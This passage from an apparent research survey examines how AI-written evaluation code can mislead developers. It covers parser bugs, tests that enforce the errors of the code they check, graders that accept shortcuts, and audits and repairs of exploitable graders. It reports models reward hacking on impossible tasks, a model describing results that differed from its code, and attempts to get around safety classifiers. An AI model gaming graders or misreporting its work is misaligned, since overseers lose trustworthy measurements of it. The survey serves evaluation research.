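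Gringras built most of the evaluation software for *Safety Under Scaffolding* with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the six models tested. GPT and Gemini models helped at some stages. The parser used to compare commercial agent frameworks accepted any standalone capital letter as an answer, including the pronoun "I". The CrewAI framework usually produced a single letter, but OpenAI's Agents SDK produced long responses, some beginning with "I can determine that". CrewAI appeared to score 48 points higher on a test of factual recall, but the gap fell to 15 points after Gringras restricted the parser to the letters A to E.

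Gringras found the bug by reading pairs of raw outputs. Repeating the statistical analysis with many different settings hadn't revealed it. The main parser already checked for valid letters, but this later one, written under time pressure, didn't. Gringras doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote that parser. There is also no sign that the bug favored Claude, since it depended on how each framework made models phrase their answers.

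Authorship is also unclear in a case that Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Pass@k*. AI tools helped with their experiment scripts, but they don't say who wrote the faulty function. It was supposed to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If c of n attempts succeeded, the formula is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The function used the number of unit tests in place of the number of attempts. A single program that passed four of ten tests therefore got a pass@5 of 1 − 6/252, or 97.6%, although it had failed the task. For three simulated agents, the function gave scores of 96% to 98%, while the correct values were 0% to 12%. Jiang and colleagues say that other harnesses make the same mistake, but they demonstrate it only in their own.

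In an audit after the first analysis, Fetanat found four defects in a program for scoring code, all of which could only create false passes. For one benchmark, the program defined the function that contained the tests but never called it. For another, it stored the tests as text and never ran them. Fetanat doesn't say who wrote the program. The effect on scores is unknown because Fetanat withheld the corrected results for trained models. Fetanat excluded from the study three models whose training signal came from the faulty program.

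Outside users can find such errors too. The team behind a public leaderboard revised Claude Opus 4.5's result on a test of scientific reproducibility after researcher Nicholas Carlini contacted them. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the model did much better with different agent software, especially after a few grading errors were fixed.

These cases probably overstate how often a developer's own tests miss bugs, because bugs that tests catch early rarely appear in papers. They also include no error rate for AI-written harnesses and no comparison with human-written ones.

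### Code that an agent writes during a test

Besides code written before the test, a security evaluation may involve code that the subject model writes during the test, for example to search a program for weaknesses. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should treat such code as a source of measurement error.

In a fictional benchmark, an agent writes a program that feeds many inputs to the target software to try to make it crash. The program crashes because of its own memory error, but the agent blames the target and reports a vulnerability. The grader checks only whether something crashed in the test environment, so it gives the agent credit for a flaw that exists only in the agent's own code. The opposite can also happen if the agent accidentally repairs a real flaw while working and then fails to find it.

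A shared error could make this worse, because an author model that also tends to treat any crash as evidence against the target may write the lenient grader in the example. A better grader would run the reported input on a clean copy of the target, without any of the agent's code. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose that evaluators monitor an agent from outside its environment, tracking the code it writes, the tools it uses and the files it opens. They don't measure how often agents mislead a grader in this way, so their argument shows only that the error is possible.

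### Whether parsing errors favor the author's family

No published study seems to compare the parsing errors of harnesses written by different model families. Existing experiments show only that a parser can fail more often on some families' answers than on others'. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often a fixed search pattern failed to find an answer on MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Responses with no answer found |
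|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.0% |
| Apertus 8B | 4.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 6.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 12.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 16.1% |

Larger models usually had fewer failures, but Apertus was an exception. Not every failure is a false fail, since some responses may contain no answer or a wrong one.

Verma found that the way a harness gets a model's answer also affects some models' scores much more than others. A harness can read the written answer or check which answer letter the model gives the highest probability. On multiple-choice questions, scores from the two methods differed by 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Some bugs affect only one company's models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists a fix for a bug that miscounted Google models' reasoning tokens, though Epoch AI didn't expect the fix to change existing scores.

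Changing the harness can also change a ranking. When Berriche and colleagues applied their standardized harness, which also changed some prompts and settings, Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on each of the eight benchmarks. RedSage-Qwen3, one of the ten models tested, has the same developers as RedSage-Bench, one of the benchmarks. The original RedSage-Bench harness stopped reading at the first line break, which lowered Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 points but didn't affect RedSage-Qwen3. RedSage-Qwen3 fell two places on RedSage-Bench under the standardized harness, but this is only weak evidence that the original harness favored it, because it also fell three or four places on two benchmarks by other developers.

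Gringras's study is the closest to a direct test, because Claude Opus 4.6 was both the main author model and a subject. When the models answered directly, the parser failed on 0.3% of Opus 4.6's responses, compared with 1.0% to 3.2% for the other five models. Leaving out these failures would raise Opus 4.6's safety score by 0.2 points and DeepSeek V3.2's by 2.3 points. The parser may have suited Opus 4.6 better, or Opus 4.6 may have followed the format more reliably. But when the software split each question into parts and combined the results, the parser failed on 5.7% of Opus 4.6's responses, the highest rate of any model.

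The same code parsed all six models' answers, with no model-specific rules. The code therefore did not deliberately favor any model, but a shared rule can still fit one model's answer format better than another's. Gringras considers this a medium risk and calls for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

The author-by-subject experiment described earlier would take less compute and labor if it were limited to parsers. The experimenters could run the parsers on saved outputs instead of rerunning the subject models, and people would only have to label the answer that each output actually gives.

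## Tests written by the model that wrote the code

A model that writes a parser or a grader often writes its unit tests in the same session. If the model misreads its instructions, it can write code based on the misreading and then write tests that require the same wrong behavior. A developer may then take the passing tests as evidence that the code is right. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis call this error propagation in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026). In error propagation, a test covers the faulty case but requires the wrong result, whereas the parser that misread "2,921" passed because none of its tests contained a comma.

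### A misreading at a boundary

Suppose the instructions for a harness say "Retry a crashed run up to three times." A run that has crashed three times should therefore get one more attempt, which makes four in all. The author model takes the sentence to mean three attempts in all, and writes this function and these tests:

```python
def may_retry(crashes):
    return crashes < 3

assert may_retry(1)
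assert may_retry(2)
assert not may_retry(3)
```

All three tests pass, but the correct condition is `crashes <= 3`, which would make the last test fail. A developer who corrects the function will see the test fail and may undo the correction.

| Test | On the wrong code | On the correct code | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assert may_retry(2)` | Passes | Passes | Misses the error |
| `assert not may_retry(3)` | Passes | Fails | Enforces the error |
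| `assert may_retry(3)` | Fails | Passes | Reveals the error |

Suppose the harness counts a run as failed when no retries are left, and each attempt crashes independently with probability c. Crashes then make a fraction c³ of all runs fail with the wrong function, and c⁴ with the correct one. A model whose attempts crash 10% of the time loses 0.1% of its runs this way instead of 0.01%, and a model whose attempts crash half the time loses 12.5% instead of 6.25%. The mistake lowers the second model's score by up to 6 points and the first's by almost nothing, so it could change their ranking even though every test passes.

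### Fault detection with the code in view

Konstantinou and colleagues measured how well models find faults in code they have already seen, using Python tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini each wrote ten programs per task. The researchers kept programs that ran normally but gave a wrong output on at least one benchmark test. They dropped those that failed more than half of the tests, since such faults are easy to find, and chose the hardest remaining program for each task.

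The models then wrote tests in two workflows. In the "agentic" workflow, the researchers inserted the faulty program into the conversation as the model's own reply to the task description, and the user then asked for tests. In the "test-driven" workflow, the model wrote tests in a new conversation that contained only the task description. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference program.

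Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. The gap was statistically significant for all five models, ranging from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini.

Seeing the code, rather than the earlier conversation, seems to cause the problem. When the researchers put the faulty program into a fresh conversation with the task description, detection was 9.1 to 18.2 points lower than with the description alone. Removing the description lowered detection by only another 1.9 points on average, so models that can see the code apparently make little use of the description. Whether the researchers asked the models to summarize the code first, to reason step by step or to check their own tests, average detection remained at least 13 points below that of the description-only tests.

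Tests written from the description alone often triggered fewer faults, meaning that their inputs less often made the faulty program behave differently from the reference. They still detected more faults, which suggests that their expected results were more often right. The number of tests doesn't explain the gap, since Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when asked to check its work and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the smaller set detected more faults. Coverage doesn't explain it either, since the tests in both workflows ran more than 95% of the lines of code on average.

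Konstantinou and colleagues describe aligned failures as cases in which the code and its tests are both wrong but agree. They call such failures frequent but don't report a separate count. The 86% of faults that the agentic workflow missed include aligned failures, but also faults that no input triggered and faults for which the test expected a different wrong result. The 11-point gap is better evidence of error propagation, because the same models detected more faults when they couldn't see the code.

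### Good inputs with wrong expected results

A September 2026 follow-up with the same five models separates the choice of test inputs from the choice of expected results. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 233,300 programs for tasks from four benchmarks. Half of the programs were written from deliberately defective descriptions. They kept 6,066 faulty programs that each gave a wrong output on at most a quarter of the available tests.

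They then assembled small test suites from the models' tests, each meeting one of three common criteria. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line, and branch coverage requires them to run both outcomes of every decision. Mutation testing makes small artificial changes to the code and counts how many the tests detect. The suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults on average but detected only 1% to 2%. In most cases where a test produced the wrong output, no test correctly flagged it.

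Detection was lower than the 14% in the July study partly because the faults were harder to detect and the suites were smaller. Test repair may also have contributed. In the July study, models could repair only tests that didn't compile, but the follow-up used the test-writing tool's default settings, which may have let models change a test because it failed on the faulty code.

Hamidi and colleagues then took the inputs that had triggered a fault, hid the code, and asked for the expected result based on the task description. For suites chosen by mutation testing, average detection rose from about 1.8% to 8.5%. GPT-5-mini gained the most, rising from 1.0% to 28.6% on BigCodeBench, while GPT-4.1-mini fell from 2.7% to zero on NaturalCodeBench.

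For suites chosen by statement or branch coverage, detection didn't change. Hamidi and colleagues explain that only the expected results had changed, not the inputs. That explains why coverage stayed the same, but new expected results should still affect detection, so it is unclear how general the improvement is. The researchers had also used the reference programs to find inputs that triggered the faults, an advantage a real tester wouldn't have.

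*Coding Triangle* (2025) had models solve problems and write test cases for them, and it also found that the expected outputs mattered most. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its solutions passed those tests up to 40% more often than the true tests. When it supplied only random inputs and the outputs came from a correct solution, the difference was at most 5%. Similarly, in model-written benchmarks, wrong reference answers gave the model that wrote them a larger advantage than its choice of questions did.

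The effect also occurs with bugs that people wrote. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the buggy version, 3.84% of their tests required the buggy behavior, compared with 0.46% when they saw the fixed version. Only 2.98% of tests revealed the bug when the models saw the buggy version, compared with 8.51% when they saw the fixed one.

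Models that wrote a larger share of bug-revealing tests from fixed code also tended to write a larger share of bug-enforcing tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.72. A more capable model may follow the code more closely, whether the code is right or wrong, in which case better models alone would not solve the problem.

### Whether a model's own code misleads it more

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that incorrect code reduced the accuracy of a model's tests less, on average, when the model had written the code itself. The reverse might be expected, since a model could repeat its mistake in the tests. The study covered 11 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3. When the models saw the task description and correct code, 73.9% of their tests were right, compared with 47.1% when the code was incorrect.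 In a separate comparison, incorrect code lowered accuracy by 17.1 points if it came from elsewhere and by 8.5 points if the model had written it.

The result varied widely between models. In 12 of the 33 cases (11 models on three benchmarks), the model's own code caused the larger drop. GPT-4 lost an average of 13.5 points with its own code and 9.9 with code from elsewhere. Some extreme values also affect the overall average. On APPS, a set of programming problems, Llama 3's tests were 51.7 points more accurate with its own incorrect code than with its own correct code, which is unlikely to be a real benefit.

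The choice of tasks may matter too. Huang and colleagues compared right and wrong programs on the same tasks, so they presumably included only tasks for which a model had written both. This would exclude tasks that a model misreads every time, and a successor seems most likely to share those misreadings.

Zhao and colleagues criticize another measurement in the 2024 study, which counted every test that passed on incorrect code as a sign that the code had misled the model. In Zhao and colleagues' data, about 94% of the tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the fixed version, so most of them were harmless. This criticism doesn't apply to the comparison between a model's own code and other code, because that comparison measured whether the tests were correct.

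No newer study seems to have repeated that comparison. Konstantinou and colleagues did not have models test other models' programs, and Zhao and colleagues used bugs from human projects. In *Accepted but Wrong*, a model's tests let through slightly fewer of its own wrong repairs than of other models', which is consistent with the 2024 finding. But the models wrote only test inputs, before they made any repair, and the expected results came from running the old program. A misreading could therefore affect which cases a model tested, but not the expected results.

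The newer work confirms that incorrect code misleads models, but it does not confirm that a model's own code misleads it less. Faulty code could also mislead a model from another family if that model sees the code before it writes the tests.

### When a harness and its tests come from one session

None of these experiments used evaluation code, so applying their results to harnesses is an inference. The situation is similar, though. Much of a harness consists of short functions that a model writes from brief instructions, and Cuadron and Gupta (2026) observed in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* that agents tend to declare a task finished once their own tests pass.

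Passing tests written by the same model can be weak evidence that code is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents developed software features in stages. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the code also passed hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. Among attempts at the same stage, 52.9% of those with passing self-tests were correct, against 47.9% of those with failing ones. In 239 stages that failed the hidden tests, the agent's tests had passed and covered every stated requirement, and the failure was not caused by an earlier one. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these failures.

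A test that enforces an error can also outlast the session that produced it. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, inserted artificial faults into 145 past code changes from three Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They then had a model write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Several code changes later, 83% to 91% of the tests that had enforced the fault still did.

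Existing tools would normally discard even those few revealing tests, because they typically accept a test only if it passes on the current code. Charoosaei and colleagues kept them for the study. In a harness, the tests that are accepted could help a faulty grader stay in use while a developer evaluates several successors with it. Users of ordinary software may complain about a wrong result, but a developer can mistake a wrong score for a fact about the model.

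### What a separate session changes

A developer can have the model write the tests in a fresh session that contains the instructions but not the code, so it can't copy its expected results from the code. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) also found such copying in the reasoning of a GPT model. Vague instructions don't necessarily cancel the benefit. In the July study, tests written from deliberately weakened MBPP descriptions detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults on average than tests written with the code in view.

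A model in a fresh session still has the same training. In the July study, tests written from the description alone missed 75% of the faults. In the September follow-up, the suites chosen by mutation testing triggered 32% of the faults but detected only 8.5%, even when the expected results were written without the code. Some of these failures must be unrelated mistakes, and in others the model may have misread the description in the same way again, but neither study separates the two.

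The more often a model repeats a misreading, the less a fresh session helps. If the author model misreads the retry rule in 5% of sessions, a new session has a 95% chance of reading it correctly. If it misreads the rule in 80% of sessions, that chance falls to 20%. A separate session is therefore a good check for occasional slips but not for habits that come from training.

Writing the tests first doesn't guarantee independence either. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that works from tests, but in most of the agent's failures, the program passed the agent's own tests and failed hidden ones. The agent revised both code and tests, so both could end up matching the same incomplete version of the task. A developer who separates the sessions should also prevent the coding session from changing a failed test until someone has checked the instructions.

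Some harness code has no written specification. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues had a model describe what the code was meant to do, then gave only that description to the model that wrote the tests. The share of bug-enforcing tests fell from 3.84% to 2.69%, and the share of bug-revealing tests rose from 2.98% to 4.50%. When the prompt included both the code and the description, the shares were 3.80% and 3.17%, so most of the benefit came from removing the code. The description can still reproduce the bug, because a model derives it from the faulty code.

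A test case from outside the model can catch some of the remaining errors. In *Accepted but Wrong*, 127 of 422 wrong repairs passed checks based on the repairing model's own test inputs. The researchers had also written one edge case for each task from the software's release notes, and these caught 95 of the 127. For the retry rule, a person could do the same by reading the instruction and writing `assert may_retry(3)`.

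## Graders that accept the shortcuts their author takes

An author model can write a grader that runs exactly as intended and still passes bad work, because nothing in the grader looks for a particular shortcut. The worked example in which one of two equally able models came out 4.4 points ahead assumed a grader like this. Whether real graders resemble it depends on a hypothesis with four steps:

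1. A model tends towards certain shortcuts when a task is hard.
2. When the model writes a grader, it doesn't think of those shortcuts as failures.
3. It therefore writes no check against them.
4. Its successor takes the same shortcuts, and the grader scores it as having done the work.

In the calendar task, for example, an author model that would fix only the dates in the bug report may accept a grader that tests only those dates.

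The hypothesis fails if any step fails. For example, a developer may have trained the successor not to take the shortcut, or the author model may recognize a shortcut in other work even though it takes the same one itself.

The kind of shortcut matters as well as the number. If t is the share of tasks on which the subject model takes one kind of shortcut, and g is the chance that the grader accepts that kind, then

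undeserved passes = t₁g₁ + t₂g₂ + …

Suppose a grader written by a model from family A accepts shortcut X 60% of the time and shortcut Y 10% of the time. A model from family A takes X on 8 tasks in 100 and Y on 2, which gives it 5 undeserved passes (4.8 + 0.2). A model from family B takes X on 2 tasks and Y on 8, which gives it 2 (1.2 + 0.8). Both models take 10 shortcuts, so their overall shortcut rates wouldn't reveal the difference.

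### Three explanations for the same false pass

A successor may pass its predecessor's grader by a shortcut because the two models share their family's habits. Alternatively, the grader may be weak and accept many kinds of bad work, or the shortcut may be one that any model might take and any author model might overlook. Testing other mistakes and other model families would help distinguish these explanations.

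| Cause of the false pass | Does the grader accept ordinary mistakes? | Do other families' graders accept the shortcut? | Do other families' models take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grader | Often | Only if they are weak too | Possibly |
| Shortcut common to all models | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Shortcut specific to one family | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

A developer who tests only its own models with its own graders can answer only the question about ordinary mistakes, so it can't tell whether a shortcut is common across model families or specific to its own.

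A successor's greater ability can also be mistaken for a family effect. A successor is usually stronger than the author model, so it may find shortcuts that the grader accepts but the author model couldn't have found. An equally strong model from another company might find them too.

### How often current models take shortcuts

Tasks with no honest solution measure the first step most clearly, because any pass must come from a shortcut. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives two Claude models' reward-hacking rates on impossible coding problems. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tests newer models in an environment built to tempt them into a shortcut.

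| Model | Test | Shortcut rate | Rate with an added line in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Tempting environment | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Tempting environment | 34% | 7% |

The line added for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview discouraged cheating, while the one added for the Fable models only identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The two tests differ too much to show a trend from April to November, and peralice chose an environment where the Fable models were known to cheat. Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

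Even these low rates may understate the problem. On a real command-line task with known flaws, Fable 5.2 also took a shortcut, and peralice tentatively concludes that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The grader correctly flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, though peralice at first suspected a bug in it. The model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences were material. A developer who accepted the model's description might have loosened the grader.

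OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a related measure, which is how often a model went beyond the target it was allowed to work on when given difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A model can game a grader without going beyond its permitted target, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra takes no shortcuts.

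Serious misbehavior is far rarer in ordinary work than in tests designed to provoke it. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5 and caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That count doesn't include gaming a grader, which is harder to notice.

Models in one family can differ widely in how often they appear to look for shortcuts. Snorkel AI (2026), which makes the coding benchmark Senior SWE-Bench, found signs that models recognized the benchmark in 49% of Claude Fable 5's runs, 16.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's, 6% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 2% of GPT-5.5's. These signs tended to coincide with a search for shortcuts, such as finding a ready-made solution. Sonnet 5's rate was closer to GPT-5.5's than to Fable 5's. A successor may therefore take the usual shortcut of the model that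 wrote its grader much more or less often than that model does. These rates don't separate one kind of shortcut from another, which a test of the hypothesis would require.

### What audits of graders found

Several audits in 2026 measured how many graders accept bad work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated auditor that reads a benchmark's code and looks for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. BenchJack found flaws including poor separation between the agent and the grader, answers the agent could access, careless text matching, and gaps in the grading logic.

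In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (published June 2026, revised November), Rajan had Claude models write patches meant to pass a task's tests without solving it, then ran each passing patch beside the reference solution to compare their behavior. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to find shortcuts in command-line tasks without seeing the grader's code.

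*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TestJack, a system that examines ordinary attempts instead of deliberate attacks. For each attempt that passed, the system writes new tests based on the task's instructions and keeps only those that the reference solution passes.

| Audit | Examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 agent benchmarks | 219 flaws, and near-perfect scores on 9 benchmarks without solving a task |
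| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 command-line tasks from 5 benchmarks | 409 accepted a shortcut (22%) |
| Rajan | 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 22.4% accepted a differing patch from Claude Sonnet 4, and 57.8% one from Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Rajan | 16 training tasks from R2E-Gym | 2 to 4 accepted a differing patch |
| Yao and colleagues | 4,487 passing attempts on 5 coding benchmarks | 1,545 violated a requirement (34.4%) |

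These rates measure different things. The BenchJack figures show the most an attacker could achieve, and models in ordinary use may never try such attacks. TestJack's figure comes from real attempts, but it includes honest oversights as well as shortcuts. If every attempt that failed the original tests was wrong, the benchmarks in the TestJack study accepted 26% of wrong answers (1,545 of 5,920), about five times the false-pass rate in the worked example.

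Rajan's main rates count any accepted patch that differs from the reference solution on some input, even though such a patch may not be wrong. When only differences on inputs described in the bug report are counted, graders accepted such a patch from Sonnet 4 on 8.2% of tasks and from Sonnet 5.5 on 21.8%. Audits that don't compare patches with the reference solution can also overcount exploits. When Sonnet 5.5 had not seen the reference solution, 31% of its supposed exploits were the correct fix.

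The increase from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5.5 is what we would expect if a stronger successor simply finds more gaps. Both models faced the same tests, and neither had written them. A developer who saw a successor exploit a grader that the author model had failed to exploit might wrongly blame a shared blind spot.

People wrote or reviewed many of these graders. Yao and colleagues note that engineers generally write benchmark tasks or take them from real projects, and that people review the tests. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 professional developers screened the tasks. Three of the five benchmarks in the TestJack study were built specifically to avoid weak tests. So graders accept plenty of bad work even when no AI wrote them, and a high false-pass rate in an AI-written grader would not by itself support the hypothesis.

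Automatically generated tasks may be more likely to accept shortcuts. SETA, a collection of such tasks for the command line, supplied 238 of the 409 tasks that accepted a shortcut in the audit by Zeng and colleagues. In their later experiment, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 90.1% of its attacks on SETA tasks and 69.9% of those on Terminal-Bench. But the SETA tasks in that experiment came from Terminal Wrench, a set of tasks that models had already exploited, so they were probably easier to attack than the average SETA task.

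Some evidence suggests that models from many developers benefit from the same weak graders. Rajan found that 130 of 134 public SWE-bench submissions passed more often on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited than on other tasks of the same difficulty, by 28.6 percentage points on average. Most of this gap arose because Sonnet 5.5 couldn't pass some of the other tasks at all. When Rajan compared the exploited tasks only with tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass, a real but modest difference remained after pooling three of its attack runs. All the submissions faced the same 49 tasks, so the 130 results aren't independent confirmations.

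Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a similar pattern in MBPP, which has only about three original tests per task. Zhang scored each task by how often a small model's programs passed those tests but failed a much larger set. The scores correlated at about 0.6 with how often wrong programs by two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, passed the same weak tests. Because the three models come from different companies, the correlation suggests that false passes depend heavily on the tests.

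### Whether weak graders teach shortcuts

A weak grader could also help create the habits that the hypothesis starts from, if a developer trains a model on work the grader accepted. Rajan examined 873 coding runs from the training data of an open model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, all of which had passed their tasks' tests. In 19.4% of them, the patch gave a different result from the reference solution on a case the bug report described. A Claude model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of all the runs to be wrong fixes. Other model reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked them. Some of the wrong fixes handled only the exact cases in the tests, as the shortcut in the calendar task did.

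A model trained on such data might learn that these fixes are acceptable and later write graders that accept them. Zhang tested part of this idea by training small models from three families with either MBPP's original tests or the larger set as the reward. For the main model, the weaker original tests raised the apparent score by 8.4 points, but on new tasks it did only 0.2 points worse than when trained with the larger set. Wrong programs that the tests accepted didn't make up a growing share of its output, and the model had already produced the same kinds of wrong answer before this training.

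The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for at most 800 steps, so a frontier model in a long training run could behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a model family's shortcuts may come from its earlier training. That training overlaps between companies, so shortcuts shared across families may be more likely than family-specific ones.

### Weaker models that strengthened graders

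The strongest challenge to the hypothesis is an October 2026 experiment by Zeng and colleagues, in which weaker models repaired graders and stronger models then attacked them. GPT-5.6-Luna repaired the graders for Terminal-Bench and SETA, and GPT-5.6-Terra repaired those for KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing faster programs for graphics processors.

The procedure first moves the grader into a separate environment that the agent can't change. A model then reads the grader's code and looks for a way to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, another copy of the model proposes a repair. The repaired grader must pass three checks: a model reviews the change, the grader accepts a set of known good solutions, and a model that has seen neither the grader's code nor a solution solves the task and passes. The cycle repeats up to 15 times.

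GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then tried to cheat the grader without seeing its code. The table shows the share of their attempts that succeeded before and after the whole procedure.

| Attacker | Terminal-Bench | SETA | KernelBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 69.0% → 20.2% | 85.5% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 90.1% → 35.1% | 93.1% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 71.2% → 27.5% | 50.9% → 1.9% |

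A model's blind spots are therefore not permanent. A model told to look for shortcuts and given repeated tries can close many that a stronger model would use. On Terminal-Bench, this cost only about $1.45 of model use per task. Wang and colleagues got similar results with BenchJack's repair cycle, which cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks.

The repaired graders were still far from secure. When Opus 5 could read the grader's code, 63.1% of its attacks on Terminal-Bench succeeded, down from 99.3% before the repairs. It broke 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three tries.

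Repairs can also cause false fails. In a version of the experiment without the three checks, Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts at Terminal-Bench was 71.2%, compared with 91.2% with them. One proposed repair accepted all 11 known good solutions but rejected a new one that relied on an additional file. On SETA, honest attempts passed 4 to 8 percentage points less often after the full procedure. The repaired graders may be rejecting some right answers, or they may be correctly rejecting wrong answers that had previously passed unnoticed.

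Rajan got much worse results from a simpler procedure, in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote tests to block exploits it had also written. The reference solution failed 61.9% of those tests. A model then judged that seven exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests showed that only one had. Apparently, a model from the same family can make a grader stricter without making it more accurate if no one runs the repaired grader on good and bad solutions.

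The models in these experiments know they are looking for cheats. The hypothesis concerns an author model that writes a grader as a routine job, without being asked to think about shortcuts. The repair experiment shows that the resulting gaps can be reduced, but it doesn't show how large they are initially or whether they favor models from the author's own family.

### Whether the effect is specific to a family

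All the repairing models in the experiment belonged to the GPT-5.6 generation, as did Sol, one of the three attackers. If Luna and Terra shared blind spots with Sol, their repairs should have left more of Sol's attacks working than of Opus 5's or Gemini's.

Zeng and colleagues' results allow a rough check. The table below compares success rates just after the separation step with those at the end, so it covers only the repairs the models made. For example, Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 19.9% to 7.8%, so 39% of it remained.

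| Share of attack success that remained | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, grader's code hidden | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| SETA, grader's code hidden | 43% | 56% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench, grader's code visible | 55% | 66% | 51% |
| SETA, grader's code visible | 77% | 78% | 83% |
| KernelBench, grader's code visible | 65% | 88% | 59% |

Sol never kept the largest share, so there is no sign of a shared blind spot here. (Attacks on KernelBench with the code hidden had almost stopped working before the repairs began, so they say little about them.)

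The check has two weaknesses. First, GPT-5.6-Sol also judged whether each successful attack was a shortcut. If it misclassifies its own family's shortcuts as legitimate work, it would have missed the attacks that matter most. Second, a repairing model may try its family's usual shortcuts first when looking for gaps, and so block more of Sol's attacks than of the others'. This could hide a shared blind spot of similar size. Separating the two effects would require repeating the repairs with a Claude or Gemini model and using a judge from outside the families under test.

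Zhang came closer to testing the second step, though with models that judged programs instead of writing graders. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro each rated its own programs and the other's, all of which had passed MBPP's weak tests. Zhang measured how often each judge ranked a correct program above a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. The two judges' rates differed by 0.025 on DeepSeek's programs and 0.048 on MiMo's. Both differences were within the margin of error, so Zhang called the question unresolved. Telling DeepSeek-V4-Pro that a program was its own didn't make it more lenient toward its own wrong programs, and may have made it slightly harsher.

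These audits and experiments support the claims that graders often accept bad work and that models from different companies can exploit the same weak graders. None of them measured whether graders written by one model family accept that family's shortcuts more often than other models' shortcuts. Such a bias remains plausible, given the evidence that models judging answers directly were more lenient toward their own errors, but it is untested for graders written as code.

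Zhang's results also suggest that judges miss some mistakes because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, whether or not the judge is from the same family. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro each scored only 0.59 to 0.64 on their own and each other's programs, but 0.89 and 0.79 respectively on programs by a much smaller model. A successor's shortcuts could get past its predecessor's grader for the same reason, and a grader from another company might miss them too.

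## What shared errors do to capability and safety conclusions

If a harness and the model it evaluates share a mistake, that mistake can affect whether the developer releases the model. There seems to be no published case in which a shared error demonstrably changed a release decision. The closest public case is Claude Opus 4.6, which helped repair the software that evaluated it.

### A model that debugged its own evaluations

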